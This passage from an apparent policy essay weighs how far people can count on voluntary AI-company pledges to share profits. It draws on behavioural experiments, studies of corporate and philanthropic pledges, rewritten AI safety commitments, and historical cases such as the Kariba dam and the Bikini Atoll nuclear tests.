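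Governments may instead keep the power to tax and regulate AI companies, and the companies may keep competing for customers. The public could then keep demanding a share, much as the poor could in a country where revolution was a constant threat. Someone who expects this future should therefore apply a smaller credibility discount than someone who expects a single company to dominate. But the smaller discount rests mainly on the public's continuing power, which would let it tax the profits even if no company had pledged anything.

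### People who keep their word anyway

The reputation model assumes that the firm cares only about money. Many people also care about keeping their word. Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, measured how much difference a promise makes when nobody can enforce it and two people play a game only once.

In their experiment, player A could end the game, leaving each player with $5, or trust player B. If A trusted B, B could either take $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and have the experimenters roll a die that gave A $12 unless it came up one. Rolling cost B $4. If A got nothing, A couldn't tell whether B had taken the $14 or the die had come up one.

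Without communication, 44% of the Bs chose to roll. When B could first send A a written message, 67% did. In a second version, which paid $7 each if A ended the game, 25% rolled without messages and 49% with them. Across both versions with messages, 79% of the Bs who promised to roll did so, compared with 33% of those who made no promise. The gap partly reflects who chose to promise, since people who already meant to roll may have been more willing to say so. Comparing games with and without messages avoids that problem and still shows a large effect.

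If the firm in the town kept its word as often as those promisers did, and nothing else went wrong, its pledge would be worth about $1,420 and would more than offset the risk. Being watched doesn't seem to explain the result. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports that a double-blind repeat of the experiment produced results statistically indistinguishable from the originals.

Charness and Dufwenberg think people keep promises largely because they feel guilty about disappointing someone's expectations. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, tested this on 192 students in Germany, each of whom played eight rounds with different partners. Each pair exchanged messages before learning which student would decide whether to roll. Vanberg then gave half the deciders a new partner. These deciders knew about the switch and could read what someone else had promised their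 new partner, but the partners did not know whether there had been one.

Deciders who had promised to roll did so 73% of the time when they kept the same partner, but only 54% of the time when they had a new partner who had received a promise from someone else. They thought both kinds of partner expected about the same from them, so expectations alone cannot explain the difference. The students seem to have cared about keeping their own word to the person they gave it to.

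This is discouraging for a company pledge, because directors who take over after the founders leave are in much the same position as the deciders with new partners. They know that people are counting on a promise, but they did not make it. Among Vanberg's students, someone else's promise had almost no effect, since deciders who kept their partner and had promised nothing rolled about as often (52%). The new directors may inherit the company's duty without feeling bound by it.

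The form of the promise matters too. In *Broken Promises*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2008) repeated their game but let B send only a ready-made promise or nothing. Players behaved much as they did when they could send no messages. A corporate statement drafted by lawyers and addressed to everyone is probably more like the ready-made promise than like a personal note.

There are other reasons to be cautious about applying these results to companies. The players decided alone, within about an hour, how to treat one person who had read their message. A board decides as a group, perhaps ten years later, under pressure from investors, and its members can tell themselves that the others are responsible. On the other hand, B gave up $4 out of $14, or 29%, which is a larger share than a tenth of a company's profits. The experiments are good evidence that an unenforceable pledge may still have some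 value, though they do little to support any particular figure when billions of dollars are at stake.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it is free and does not change what anyone stands to gain from their later choices. A pledge on a company's website is close to cheap talk, except that breaking it can hurt the company's reputation and trouble the consciences of the people who made it. A company can post such a pledge whether or not it intends to pay.

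A costly signal can distinguish a sincere firm from an insincere one because an insincere firm loses more by sending it. In economist Michael Spence's 1973 example, employers can infer from a degree that someone is able, even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as able students find it easier to finish.

*Can High Prices Ensure Product Quality* explains Klein and Leffler's argument that heavy advertising can reassure buyers because it suggests that the firm earns a large premium on its sales, which it would lose by cheating. Similarly, a company that spends heavily to launch a public fund might show that it values its reputation today. But that money is gone whether or not the company later pays what it pledged, so having spent it gives a future board no reason to keep the pledge.

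A deposit gives the board a reason to pay. Suppose the firm that owes $100 million has placed $60 million with an independent trustee, who will give it to the town if the firm defaults. Breaking the pledge would now cost the firm $45 million in reputation and $60 million in cash, so paying is cheaper. A sincere firm expects to get its deposit back and loses little except the use of the money in the meantime, while an insincere firm expects to lose all of it. Because the trustee needs the power to decide whether the firm has defaulted, a deposit is already a partial form of enforcement.

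A firm's refusal to provide security is also evidence about its intentions. Suppose half of the firms that make such pledges would pay, and that 80% of the payers but only 10% of the non-payers would agree to a deposit. Out of 100 firms, 10 payers and 45 non-payers would refuse. A firm that refused would therefore have only an 18% chance of paying, and its pledge would be worth about $330 to each resident instead of $900. If deposits were so expensive that 60% of the payers refused, the chance would be 40% and the pledge would be worth $720. So an AI company that declines to secure its pledge should explain what the security would have cost.

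### What a resident can expect and what the firm owes her

A resident might object to the whole calculation. If the firm promised her $3,000 and the venture has succeeded, it owes her $3,000, however unreliable its directors are. A discount seems to treat a broken promise as bad luck and to reduce her claim because the firm is untrustworthy.

The resident is right that the credibility discount doesn't reduce what the firm owes her. A bank may value a $100 loan to an unreliable borrower at $60 in its accounts, but the borrower still owes $100. The discount similarly measures how much the resident can count on receiving.

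It also doesn't show whether she has a right to the money. A resident who relies on the directors' goodwill and one who holds a contract might both have a 95% chance of payment after success, and so the same $1,710 on average, but only the one with the contract could sue for the money.

So the town council can apply the discount when deciding whether to let the firm start work, but the firm cannot later justify paying each resident only $900 by saying that nobody had reason to expect more.

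## How often do companies keep voluntary pledges?

The chances of payment in the town example were invented. A council that wanted a realistic figure would start with a base rate, meaning how often people have kept similar pledges. Researchers have measured this rate in several fields, but they disagree about what counts as keeping a pledge, and their results range from under 10% to over 60%.

### What AI companies told the White House

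In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, covering safety testing, security and public trust. Apple joined them in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company offers rewards to outsiders who report flaws in its AI systems. Two of the researchers independently scored every company, agreed on 76% of the answers, and settled the rest with their co-authors. A company earned a point for a question only if material it had published by the end of 2024 showed that the answer was yes.

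The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had only about five months to act. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy of the model. At least ten of the 16 companies scored zero on this, and the average was either 17% or 23%, depending on which of Palantir's scores is correct. Wang and colleagues give it as 0% in one place and 100% in another.

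The commitment closest to a promise of public benefit was to help with society's greatest challenges. It covered researching problems such as cancer and climate change, training students and workers, and helping citizens understand AI. Companies scored an average of 35% on it, and none earned the point for helping citizens understand AI.

None of the 16 companies satisfied all 30 questions, and nine satisfied at least half. How many kept the pledge therefore depends on how many questions a company must satisfy, and the 53% average is not the chance that a company keeps its word.

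The scores also measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences against theft. Other scores are probably too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but only half of the 16 make models that produce them. Every company reported what its models can do, but they all had commercial reasons to do so anyway. Wang and colleagues therefore cannot tell how much the commitments changed the companies' behaviour.

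### Targets with a deadline

A numerical target with a date should be easier to check. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) tracks 1,041 companies that had set targets for cutting their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. It includes only targets that ran for more than three years and covered most of a company's emissions from its own operations or from the energy it bought. The results come from what the companies reported to CDP, an organisation that collects climate disclosures.

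Of these companies, 633 (61%) met their targets, 88 (8.5%) missed them, and 320 (31%) stopped reporting on them and never disclosed the outcome. Finnair had a target of this kind, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). When 2020 arrived, Finnair's financial statements did not mention the target, and the airline had set new ones for 2025 and 2045.

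The success rate is 88% if we leave out the 320 companies and 61% if we count them all as failures. Some of them had set absolute targets, which Jiang and colleagues could check against the companies' disclosed emissions. About 63% of these companies would have missed their targets. If the same were true of all 320, the overall success rate would be about 72%.

Companies that missed their targets faced few consequences. The media covered only three of the 88 failures, and Jiang and colleagues found no significant effect on share prices or environmental ratings. Yet companies had gained better ratings and more favourable coverage when they announced the targets. Concern for reputation won't make a firm keep a pledge if nobody notices when the firm breaks it. Shares in two of the three companies in the news, Kraft Heinz and FedEx, did fall by about 6% and 4% respectively, relative to what would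 be expected from market movements. All three had admitted the failure in their own reports, so the few companies that suffered may have been those that were honest about missing their targets.

The 61% figure has other weaknesses. Companies supplied the data themselves and chose their own targets, so some may have promised only what they already expected to achieve. Targets like these are still popular. *Emission Impossible* (Tonello 2026) reports that 84% of S&P 500 companies disclosed a climate target in 2025, and that many of these targets are at risk.

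A deadline is less useful for judging individual companies when a whole industry makes the pledge together. In 2010 the Consumer Goods Forum, an association of large manufacturers and retailers, pledged to help achieve zero net deforestation by 2020. In 2020 producers were still clearing forest to supply its members with beef, soy, palm oil and paper. The industry clearly missed its goal, but this doesn't give a success rate for individual companies, because it is harder to say which of them broke their word. Each had promised only to help, and a company that had bought some certified palm oil could say that it had helped.

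### When there is no target to miss

In August 2019, 181 chief executives signed a statement by the Business Roundtable, an association of leaders of large American companies. They committed to delivering value to employees, customers, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. In *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022) looked for signs of this commitment in the official documents of 128 listed companies whose chief executives had signed.

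Within two years, 105 of the companies had updated their board governance guidelines. Only nine changed the wording about the company's purpose, and 57 kept language that put shareholders first. Shareholders at 26 companies submitted proposals about carrying out the statement. All 26 companies opposed them, and most said signing had not required them to change anything.

A company can treat its workers better without rewriting its guidelines, so these figures are weak evidence about conduct. *CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values* (Dammann and Lawrence, 2024) found that the signatories already scored better than other companies on treatment of employees and communities, and that signing predicted further improvement. But *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* (Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2023) found no evidence that signatories had acted on the statement. The dispute is hard to settle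 because the statement specified no amount or date.

Dammann and Lawrence argue that critics mistake the statement's purpose, which was to inform investors about what chief executives believe, not to create duties. Signing is a credible signal, they say, because hypocrites are more likely to be caught acting against the statement. If they are right, a pledge can be useful evidence about a company even if it doesn't change what the company does.

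Outsiders could measure the effects of the chemical industry's pledge. Public trust in chemical companies had collapsed after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1989 the main American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a code that required its members to keep improving their environmental and safety performance. Members set their own goals and assessed their own progress. When King and Lenox examined the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

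King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions reports that US law requires from factories and adjusting for the toxicity of each chemical. Members reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members, although the difference was not statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, thought this method dealt poorly with companies choosing whether to join. Using a different method on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, they still found no benefit from membership. In some versions of their analysis, members' toxic air pollution rose by 7–9% relative to that of similar plants, after allowing for plant size.

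These results do not show that members broke their word. The industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half during the years King and Lenox examined, so many members probably improved, as they had promised. But they did no better than companies that had promised nothing. To calculate a credibility discount, the council needs to know only how likely the benefit is. But a company that offers its pledge as a reason to accept a risk should also be able to show that the pledge makes the benefit more likely.

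According to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025), nearly 1,200 facilities run by Responsible Care members now undergo third-party audits, and members have cut their greenhouse gas emissions per unit of output by 14% since 2017. Without a comparison with non-members, we can't tell how much of the reduction is due to the programme.

### Giving away a fortune

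Unlike cutting pollution, which can save a company money, sharing profits means giving money away. The closest large test of a promise to do that is the Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett founded in 2010. The Giving Pledge's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes it as a promise by very rich people to give most of their wealth to charity during their lives or in their wills. Signers choose their own causes and give at their own pace. Anthropic's co-founders have made a similar pledge to donate a larger share of their wealth, 80%.

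*The Giving Pledge at 15* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much American signers had given. It counted signers as having kept the pledge if their donations made up at least half of the total of their donations and remaining wealth. Of the 32 individuals and couples who signed in 2010 and were still billionaires, only Laura and John Arnold had kept it. They had given away $4.76 billion and had $2.93 billion left. Of the 22 signers who had died, eight had given at least half.

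Lutz (2025), in *Bill and Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett’s Giving Pledge*, reported these results under a headline that only nine of 256 signers had followed through. That figure counts the Arnolds and the eight who died, out of everyone who ever signed, including people whose giving Collins and colleagues did not assess. It also counts living signers as failures, although the pledge allows them to leave the money in their wills. And the group of 32 is biased because it omits seven signers who were no longer billionaires largely because they had given so much away.

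The signers who have died are a better test, because their lifetime giving is complete. Eight of the 22 (36%) gave away at least half their wealth, though some of the other estates were still unsettled. The 36% also leaves out signers who gave less than half. The average signer who died had given away 43% of their wealth, so charities may have received a good deal more than the 36% suggests.

The Giving Pledge replied that Collins and colleagues had used incomplete data and had excluded gifts to foundations. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that their record is incomplete, and many donors keep their gifts private. But Collins and colleagues did count gifts to foundations. About 80% of the estimated $206 billion that the 2010 signers had given went to private foundations. A signer can therefore keep the pledge by moving money to a foundation that the family controls, long before the money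 reaches a working charity.

Many signers fell behind because they kept getting richer. The combined wealth of the 32 had grown by 283% since 2010. Buffett had given away about $55 billion but still had $162 billion, so he had given only 25% of the combined total. An AI founder who promised a share of a fast-growing fortune would have the same difficulty, and would owe the most if the company far exceeded expectations.

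Signers can also change their minds. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, quietly withdrew in 2024, and Larry Ellison of Oracle "amended" his pledge with for-profit efforts in mind, according to Newser's *Billionaires Are Starting to Cool to the Giving Pledge*. Angelo (2026) reported in *Peter Thiel is actively convincing billionaires to abandon The Giving Pledge* that Thiel, an investor, has been urging others to leave. Even so, Collins does not want the Giving Pledge to close. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that it had helped get very rich donors to explain their giving in public and learn from one another (*Is the Giving Pledge Living Up to Its Potential?*, 2025).

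### AI pledges that companies rewrote

AI companies have changed several of their pledges, including OpenAI's profit cap. Three other pledges they changed were about safety or weapons, and were specific enough for outsiders to notice the change.

In July 2023 OpenAI said that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to aligning superintelligent AI, which means getting systems far more capable than people to do what people intend. The two leaders of the team responsible left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team, saying it was spreading the work across its other research groups. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, said the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and *Fortune* reported, citing unnamed sources, that it had never received the promised share. That summer Altman described the commitment as 20% for safety efforts across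 the whole company, which is easier to meet because far more work counts towards it. The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still argue that it has time left.

In 2018, after employees protested against a military contract, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons. It removed the list in February 2025. Google's leaders explained that countries were competing for leadership in AI, and that democracies should lead and work with companies to support national security. Google had said in 2018 that it was willing to adapt its approach as it learned.

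Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up with their capabilities. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally in a February 2026 revision, arguing that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it adds regular public reports on risk.

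That argument and Google's may both be correct. But the two companies already had rivals when they made their pledges, and a promise to hold back matters most when others might not. A company that had promised the public a share of its profits could use the same reasoning, since a rival that shared nothing would have more to spend on computer chips.

These three cases are well known because the pledges changed, so they can't be used to estimate how often companies keep pledges. They do show how a company can avoid clearly breaking a pledge by replacing or reinterpreting the terms before anyone tests its compliance. A later audit may then find that the company has done everything it currently promises.

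### Which kinds of pledge last?

| Pledge | Deadline | Could outsiders measure it? | Who monitored it? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | None | Partly | Nobody officially | Average score of 53% |
| Emissions targets | 2020 | Yes | Companies reported their own results | 61% met |
| Zero net deforestation | 2020 | For the industry, but not for each member's share | Nobody with power over members | Missed |
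| Business Roundtable statement | None | Hardly | Nobody officially | 9 of 105 updated guidelines changed the stated purpose |
| Responsible Care before 2002 | None | Yes, but with no required level | Members assessed themselves | No better than non-members |
| Giving Pledge | Death, or the will | Partly, since many gifts are private | Nobody officially | 8 of the 22 who died |

Of the pledges compared here, those with dates and measurable targets were kept most often, but the comparison is rough because the pledges also differ in their financial return. An emissions target may pay for itself through lower energy bills, while giving away half a fortune does not, so the emissions targets might have been kept more often than the Giving Pledge even if neither had a deadline.

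Comparisons within one field are more reliable. Jiang and colleagues found that companies whose emissions got more media coverage were more likely to meet their targets and less likely to stop mentioning them. But companies in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure met their targets less often, because they stopped mentioning more of them. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a company under pressure may prefer dropping a target to missing it. If so, a monitor needs to keep a copy of the original pledge and ask about it on the due date, even if the company no longer mentions it.

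Monitoring also seems to work better when somebody can act on the results. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with a similar programme in the American nuclear industry, which the scholar Joseph Rees judged highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The nuclear programme could pass its findings to the government regulator, which in one case then ordered a plant to shut down. But the nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition, so the threat of a shutdown may not explain all of the programme's success.

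### Why one percentage would mislead

The average success rate in the three studies that counted how many companies or people did a particular thing depends on how the studies are weighted. Pooling all the cases gives 650 successes out of 1,168, or 56%. The successes are 633 companies with emissions targets, nine Roundtable companies and eight signers of the Giving Pledge. In the town, if the venture has a 60% chance of success, 56% is almost exactly the chance of payment needed for the pledge to offset the risk. But 89% of the pooled cases are emissions targets. If each field counts equally, the average falls to 35%, and the firm's pledge is worth only about $630 to each resident, well short of the $1,000 expected loss.

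This is an example of the reference-class problem, in which a case belongs to many classes that can have different base rates. The firm's pledge is a definite corporate commitment, like an emissions target, but it is also a pledge to give away money after a success, like the Giving Pledge. It doesn't belong with the legally binding undertakings that bidders give in some company takeovers, because nobody can enforce it. A narrower class will resemble the firm's pledge more closely but contain fewer cases. The narrowest useful class would be companies that promised the public a share of enormous AI profits and then earned those profits, but no company has done this yet.

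A reasonable starting range for the chance that the firm in the town keeps its pledge is 36% to 61%. Both figures come from definite pledges that had come due, and the 61% figure counts every vanished target as a failure. The 36% figure is much less certain. Even if the 22 signers who died were a random sample, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 20% to 57%. The pledge is worth about $650 to each resident at 36% and about $1,090 at 61%, so the council cannot tell from past experience alone whether the pledge outweighs the risk.

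No such range is defensible for an AI company's pledge to share a windfall. Nobody has studied companies that owed the public much of their unprecedented profits, and most AI pledges lack the date and amount that made the emissions targets checkable. Those differences are good reasons to treat 61% as optimistic, but the studies do not show how much lower the figure should be.

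## Did the public receive the benefits promised from earlier risky technologies and large projects?

Long before AI, governments and companies exposed people to serious risks and pointed to wider benefits, and the results are now known. Some of those benefits reached the public. The rest never existed, went to other people, or were owed by someone who didn't provide them. A court can order someone to provide a benefit they owe, but that doesn't help when the benefit doesn't exist.

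### Electricity too cheap to meter

In September 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers that "our children" could expect electricity "too cheap to meter". He also predicted longer lives, safer travel and an end to great famines. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, notes that no commercial nuclear power plant was in service when he spoke. The first, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, began supplying the grid in December 1957.

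People still argue about what Strauss meant, because he didn't name a source of power. In 1980 an industry group, the Atomic Industrial Forum, argued that he was thinking of fusion, the joining of light atoms, which his agency was then researching in secret. The reactors that utilities built use fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. In the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*, the agency's historian, Thomas Wellock, finds no evidence for the fusion theory in Strauss's papers. The speech dealt with fission. When reporters asked Strauss a few days later about commercial power from "atomic piles", he repeated the prediction and said the day might be close. He was far more cautious about fusion when he revealed the secret programme in 1955.

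Whichever he meant, Strauss was making a prediction, not a promise. He told the writers that a serious government body should not make predictions, and that he was making his as a private person. The power industry rejected the phrase almost immediately. The president of one utility called it a myth because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. Even if fuel had been free, households would still have paid for the power stations and the wires.

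People who lived near the reactors bore much of the risk of an accident, under a law that capped the industry's liability. The country did get a large new source of electricity, which still supplies nearly a fifth of its power, but customers paid for it by the meter. They had no claim to anything cheaper, and a claim wouldn't have helped, because the benefit Strauss described never existed.

### Kariba's electricity

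The World Commission on Dams' *Dams and Development* (2000) concluded that large dams had brought considerable benefits but had too often imposed unacceptable burdens on displaced people, downstream communities, taxpayers and the environment. The commission estimated that dams had physically displaced 40–80 million people, a figure quoted in World Rainforest Movement's *The World Commission on Dams report*. It also found that dams had generally supplied less electricity, water and flood control than their sponsors predicted, and that the benefits had gone to people who were already well off, according to Bretton Woods Project's *World Commission report has far-reaching implications* (2000).

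The British colonial authorities built the Kariba Dam on the Zambezi in the 1950s to power the industries of Southern Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe) and the copper mines of Northern Rhodesia (now Zambia). The reservoir flooded the homes of about 57,000 people. According to NewsDay's *The forgotten river people of Binga*, 34,000 of them lived on what is now the Zambian side and 23,000 on the Zimbabwean side. They had farmed the fertile riverbanks, and the authorities moved them to dry, rocky land where crops failed.

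River Resource Hub's *Kariba Dam, Zambia / Zimbabwe* reports that the authorities promised the displaced communities irrigation and electricity at their new sites. Samson Nyowani, who was 15 when he had to leave, told the news agency IPS in 2013 that he remembered the colonial government promising electricity in people's houses, and the villagers insisting on it even though the houses were thatched with grass. More than 50 years later, his village still had no electricity, even in its clinic and schools, and neither did most of the other resettlement villages.

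The exact terms of the promise are uncertain because much of the evidence comes from campaigners and from very old memories. It is easier to establish whether a village has electricity. The dam worked, and its power went to the mines and factories it was built to supply. Like the American workers who lost their jobs to Chinese imports, the displaced people bore the losses while others gained a great deal.

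Under a plan to share those gains, local communities would have received part of the charges on the dam's water and electricity, but River Resource Hub's *Legacy of Dams on the Zambezi* reports that nobody introduced the charges. The communities had instead received a few grinding mills, paid for by golf tournaments and sales of books and videos. They had no contract to enforce, and the colonial government no longer exists. According to Bulawayo24, the human rights group ZimRights has helped the people of Mola, in Zimbabwe, with a legal application for water and locally generated electricity. Even if they succeed, most of those who made the original sacrifice will not live to benefit.

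### Medicines that left after the trial

Drug trials put far fewer people at risk than dams do, and researchers are supposed to get each volunteer's consent. When a company tests a medicine in a poorer country, the volunteers risk side effects, and others in the country may hope to use the medicine if it works. In its 2002 international guidelines, the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences encouraged that hope by telling sponsors to make every effort to ensure that a successful product would be reasonably available to the population in which they had tested it.

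In a 2021 article in *JAMA Network Open*, Jennifer Miller and colleagues examined how often new drugs become available in the countries where they are tested. They followed 34 new drugs from large companies that the US regulator approved in 2012 and 2014. Five years after US approval, only five had reached the market in every country that hosted their trials. Of the 70 countries that supplied volunteers, 22 had access to the drugs they had helped to test. Access was lowest in Africa.

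Even when a new medicine reaches the market, many people may be unable to afford it. Núria Homedes and Antonio Ugalde found in 2015 that many of the new medicines tested and sold in Latin America cost more than a month's minimum wage there.

Patients in richer countries were taking these drugs, but the guidelines gave the host countries no right to a supply. Companies sometimes have decent reasons for not selling a drug in a country. The country may have few patients with the disease, or a cheaper treatment may work nearly as well. An ethics committee can demand a plan for access before it approves a trial, but it has little power over the company after the trial ends.

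People sometimes get a medicine later from someone other than the company that tested it. In 2000 a year's treatment for HIV cost more than $10,000 per patient. The following year an Indian manufacturer offered a generic version for about $350, and public programmes later paid to treat millions of Africans. Competition and public money did far more for these patients than any promise by the companies that ran the original trials.

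### Bikini's unpaid award

The people of Bikini Atoll, a ring of coral islands in the Marshall Islands, eventually had a claim with an exact figure. In February 1946, the American military governor visited them after church and asked them to leave temporarily so that the United States could test nuclear weapons. *Addressing the challenges and barriers to the full realization and enjoyment* (2024), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), quotes him as saying it was for "the good of mankind and to end all world wars". The Naval History and Heritage Command, which keeps the US Navy's historical records, says that 165 Bikinians voted to go. Because the request came from a military governor, it is hard to know how free that vote was.

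Nobody could have said exactly what the good of mankind required, but the assurance to the islanders was much more definite. According to the Nuclear Claims Tribunal's *Memorandum of Decision and Order*, American officials told them they could come home after the first series of tests, which was due to end in early 1947.

The United States had exploded 23 bombs at Bikini by 1958. The islanders starved on the first atoll the Navy took them to and later settled on Kili, a small island with no lagoon for fishing. In 1968 the United States announced that Bikini was habitable again, and some families returned. Ten years later it had to move them out because they were taking in dangerous amounts of radioactive caesium from their food. One boy who had lived there as a small child died of lymphoma at the age of 11, and the tribunal attributed the cancer to his exposure.

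In a settlement that took effect in 1986, the United States accepted responsibility for compensating the Marshall Islanders. The settlement provided a $150 million trust fund, and the Marshall Islands set up a tribunal to decide claims. In March 2001 the tribunal awarded the Bikinians $563,315,500. About half was for the lost use of their land, and most of the rest was for cleaning it up. But the settlement had set aside only $45.75 million to pay all the tribunal's awards. The Bikinians received $1.5 million in 2002 and $0.8 million in 2003, together 0.4% of their award.

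The people of Bikini sued the United States for the rest of their compensation. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit dismissed the case in *People of Bikini v. United States* (2009) because the settlement barred US courts from hearing claims arising from the nuclear tests, though the judges wrote that their sense of justice made the case hard to turn away. The settlement allowed the Marshall Islands to ask Congress for more money if the original sum proved "manifestly inadequate", but Congress had no duty to provide any. The Marshall Islands asked in 2000, and as of 2024 Congress had not acted on the request.

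The award therefore fails the five-part test. It had an exact amount, a named claimant and a tribunal to hear the case, but it lacked an effective remedy because the fund was almost empty and only the debtor could refill it.

The 0.4% figure makes the American record look worse than it was. *U.S. Reparations for Damages*, a page on the Bikinians' own website, lists earlier trust funds worth $116 million and another $75 million payable over 15 years. The tribunal deducted this compensation before setting its award. If we take these sums at face value and ignore interest, the Bikinians received about a quarter of their assessed losses. The US government estimates that it has provided $850 million to all the affected communities. But the tribunal assessed claims of more than $2.3 billion, and OHCHR reports that no claimant has received full compensation.

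Some of the money the Bikinians did receive is now gone. For more than three decades, the US government approved the annual budgets of their resettlement fund. It gave up that control in 2017 at the request of the Bikinians' local council, according to the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Statement on the Kili Bikini Ejit Resettlement Trust Fund*. The fund held $59 million then but only $100,000 by 2023, according to Civil Beat's *Nuclear Descendants In Hawaii Are Incensed By Blown Bikini Atoll Reparation Funds* (2023), and Bikinians in Hawaii were accusing the council of mismanagement. Even when a company pays into a public fund, people may not receive the money if nobody independent oversees the trustees.

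The dispute continues. In October 2026 the Marshall Islands delegation asked the UN Human Rights Council how there could be justice when those responsible called the matter settled (Tamil Guardian, *Marshall Islands still waiting for justice 80 years after US nuclear tests*, 2026). The United States did not take part in the discussion.

### Vaccines that reached people

The benefits of polio vaccination came quickly and went largely to the group that had taken the risk of testing it. In 1954, more than 600,000 American schoolchildren received injections of Jonas Salk's new vaccine or a placebo, and over a million others took part without an injection. Families hoped for protection from a disease that had struck about 58,000 Americans in 1952. The researchers announced in April 1955 that the vaccine worked, and by 1957 the country had fewer than 6,000 cases a year.

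The charity now called the March of Dimes paid for the polio vaccine trial and, before anyone knew the results, committed $9 million to buying vaccine for schoolchildren. The families in the trial therefore didn't have to trust a manufacturer to share its gains. Congress then gave the states money for vaccination.

The vaccine also did harm. Within weeks of its approval, Cutter Laboratories sold batches containing live virus, which paralysed about 200 people and killed ten. In *Gottsdanker v. Cutter Laboratories* (1960), a California appeals court upheld damages for two of the injured children, even though the jury had found the company not negligent. The vaccine's success did not compensate these children, but they had a legal claim they could enforce.

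Smallpox eradication comes closer to a pledge to humanity. The World Health Organization (WHO) began an intensified campaign in 1967, health workers found the last natural case in Somalia ten years later, and the WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Nobody could have sued the WHO for giving up, but everyone now benefits, including people who never had the vaccine and people born since.

I think the smallpox campaign delivered its promised benefits mainly because nobody can keep the eradication of a disease for themselves. Rich countries could safely stop vaccinating their own children only when smallpox had gone from poor countries too, so they had a selfish reason to finish the job. A company with large profits from AI has the opposite incentive, because it loses whatever it gives away. The campaign also started with a vaccine already known to work. Even with those advantages, such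 efforts can fall short. In 1988 governments resolved to eradicate polio by 2000, and although cases have fallen by more than 99%, they have still not succeeded.

### How often do large projects disappoint?

Bikini and smallpox eradication are famous because one turned out so badly and the other so well, so we can't use them to estimate how often promised benefits arrive. Someone could pick a dozen dams and bombs to argue that technology companies always break their word, or a dozen vaccines to argue the reverse. A fairer method is to collect projects without regard to how they ended and compare each result with the forecast.

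Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher who studies very large projects, has come closer than most to answering this question. In *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (2005), he and two colleagues compared forecast and actual traffic for 210 transport projects in 14 countries. The 27 railways attracted on average only about half the passengers forecast, and the forecasts were too high for nine railways in ten. Traffic on the 183 roads was nearly 10% above forecast on average, but half of the road forecasts were wrong by more than 20% in either direction.

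Flyvbjerg suspects that some promoters exaggerate to win funding. That could explain the difference, since a new railway often has to compete hard for public money. The figures for roads at least show that planners don't always overestimate.

Flyvbjerg and his colleagues could use only projects with available data, so the sample was not random. They think this probably makes the record look better than it is, since promoters have reason to withhold embarrassing figures. Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, who in 2018 criticized Flyvbjerg's related research on cost overruns, argue that samples of this kind cannot represent infrastructure projects in general. Both may be right, and the true shortfall for railways could be larger or smaller than half. In any case, 27 railways are too few to support many conclusions about dams, let alone AI.

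The town council should still take this kind of error seriously, because it comes on top of the credibility discount. Suppose the firm had pledged each resident a share of its profits instead of a fixed sum, and had forecast that each share would come to $3,000. If profits were half the forecast, each resident would get $1,500. With a 60% chance of success, the pledge would be worth $900 at the start, which is less than the expected loss of $1,000, even if the firm were certain to honour it.

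### Which failure threatens AI pledges?

If AI never earns the profits that its developers expect, a share of them will be worth as little as Strauss's free electricity. Stronger contracts would not help then, though more sceptical forecasts might. If AI does earn them, the greater danger is a repeat of Kariba. The benefits would be real, but they would go to shareholders and paying customers. Few of AI companies' statements give people exposed to the risks a claim to any of the money, so a company could keep almost all of it without defaulting on a debt. Those people could also miss out on medicines that AI helps to discover, if they cannot afford them.

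The Bikinians' problem would become more important if companies made their pledges binding. A company could owe the public a stated share and still pay only a token amount, by keeping the money out of claimants' reach or persuading a government to close the courts to them. Public institutions can do better. Alaska, for example, pays its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund.

The people in the Zambezi valley had the most bargaining power before the water rose, when they still occupied land that the dam's builders needed. A share of the dam's revenue agreed then, or power lines built before they moved, would have been worth more to them than a promise of electricity later. The World Commission on Dams recommended including everyone who bears the risks in negotiations before a project is chosen. Most people exposed to AI's risks have no land that a developer needs, so governments would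 have to bargain for them.

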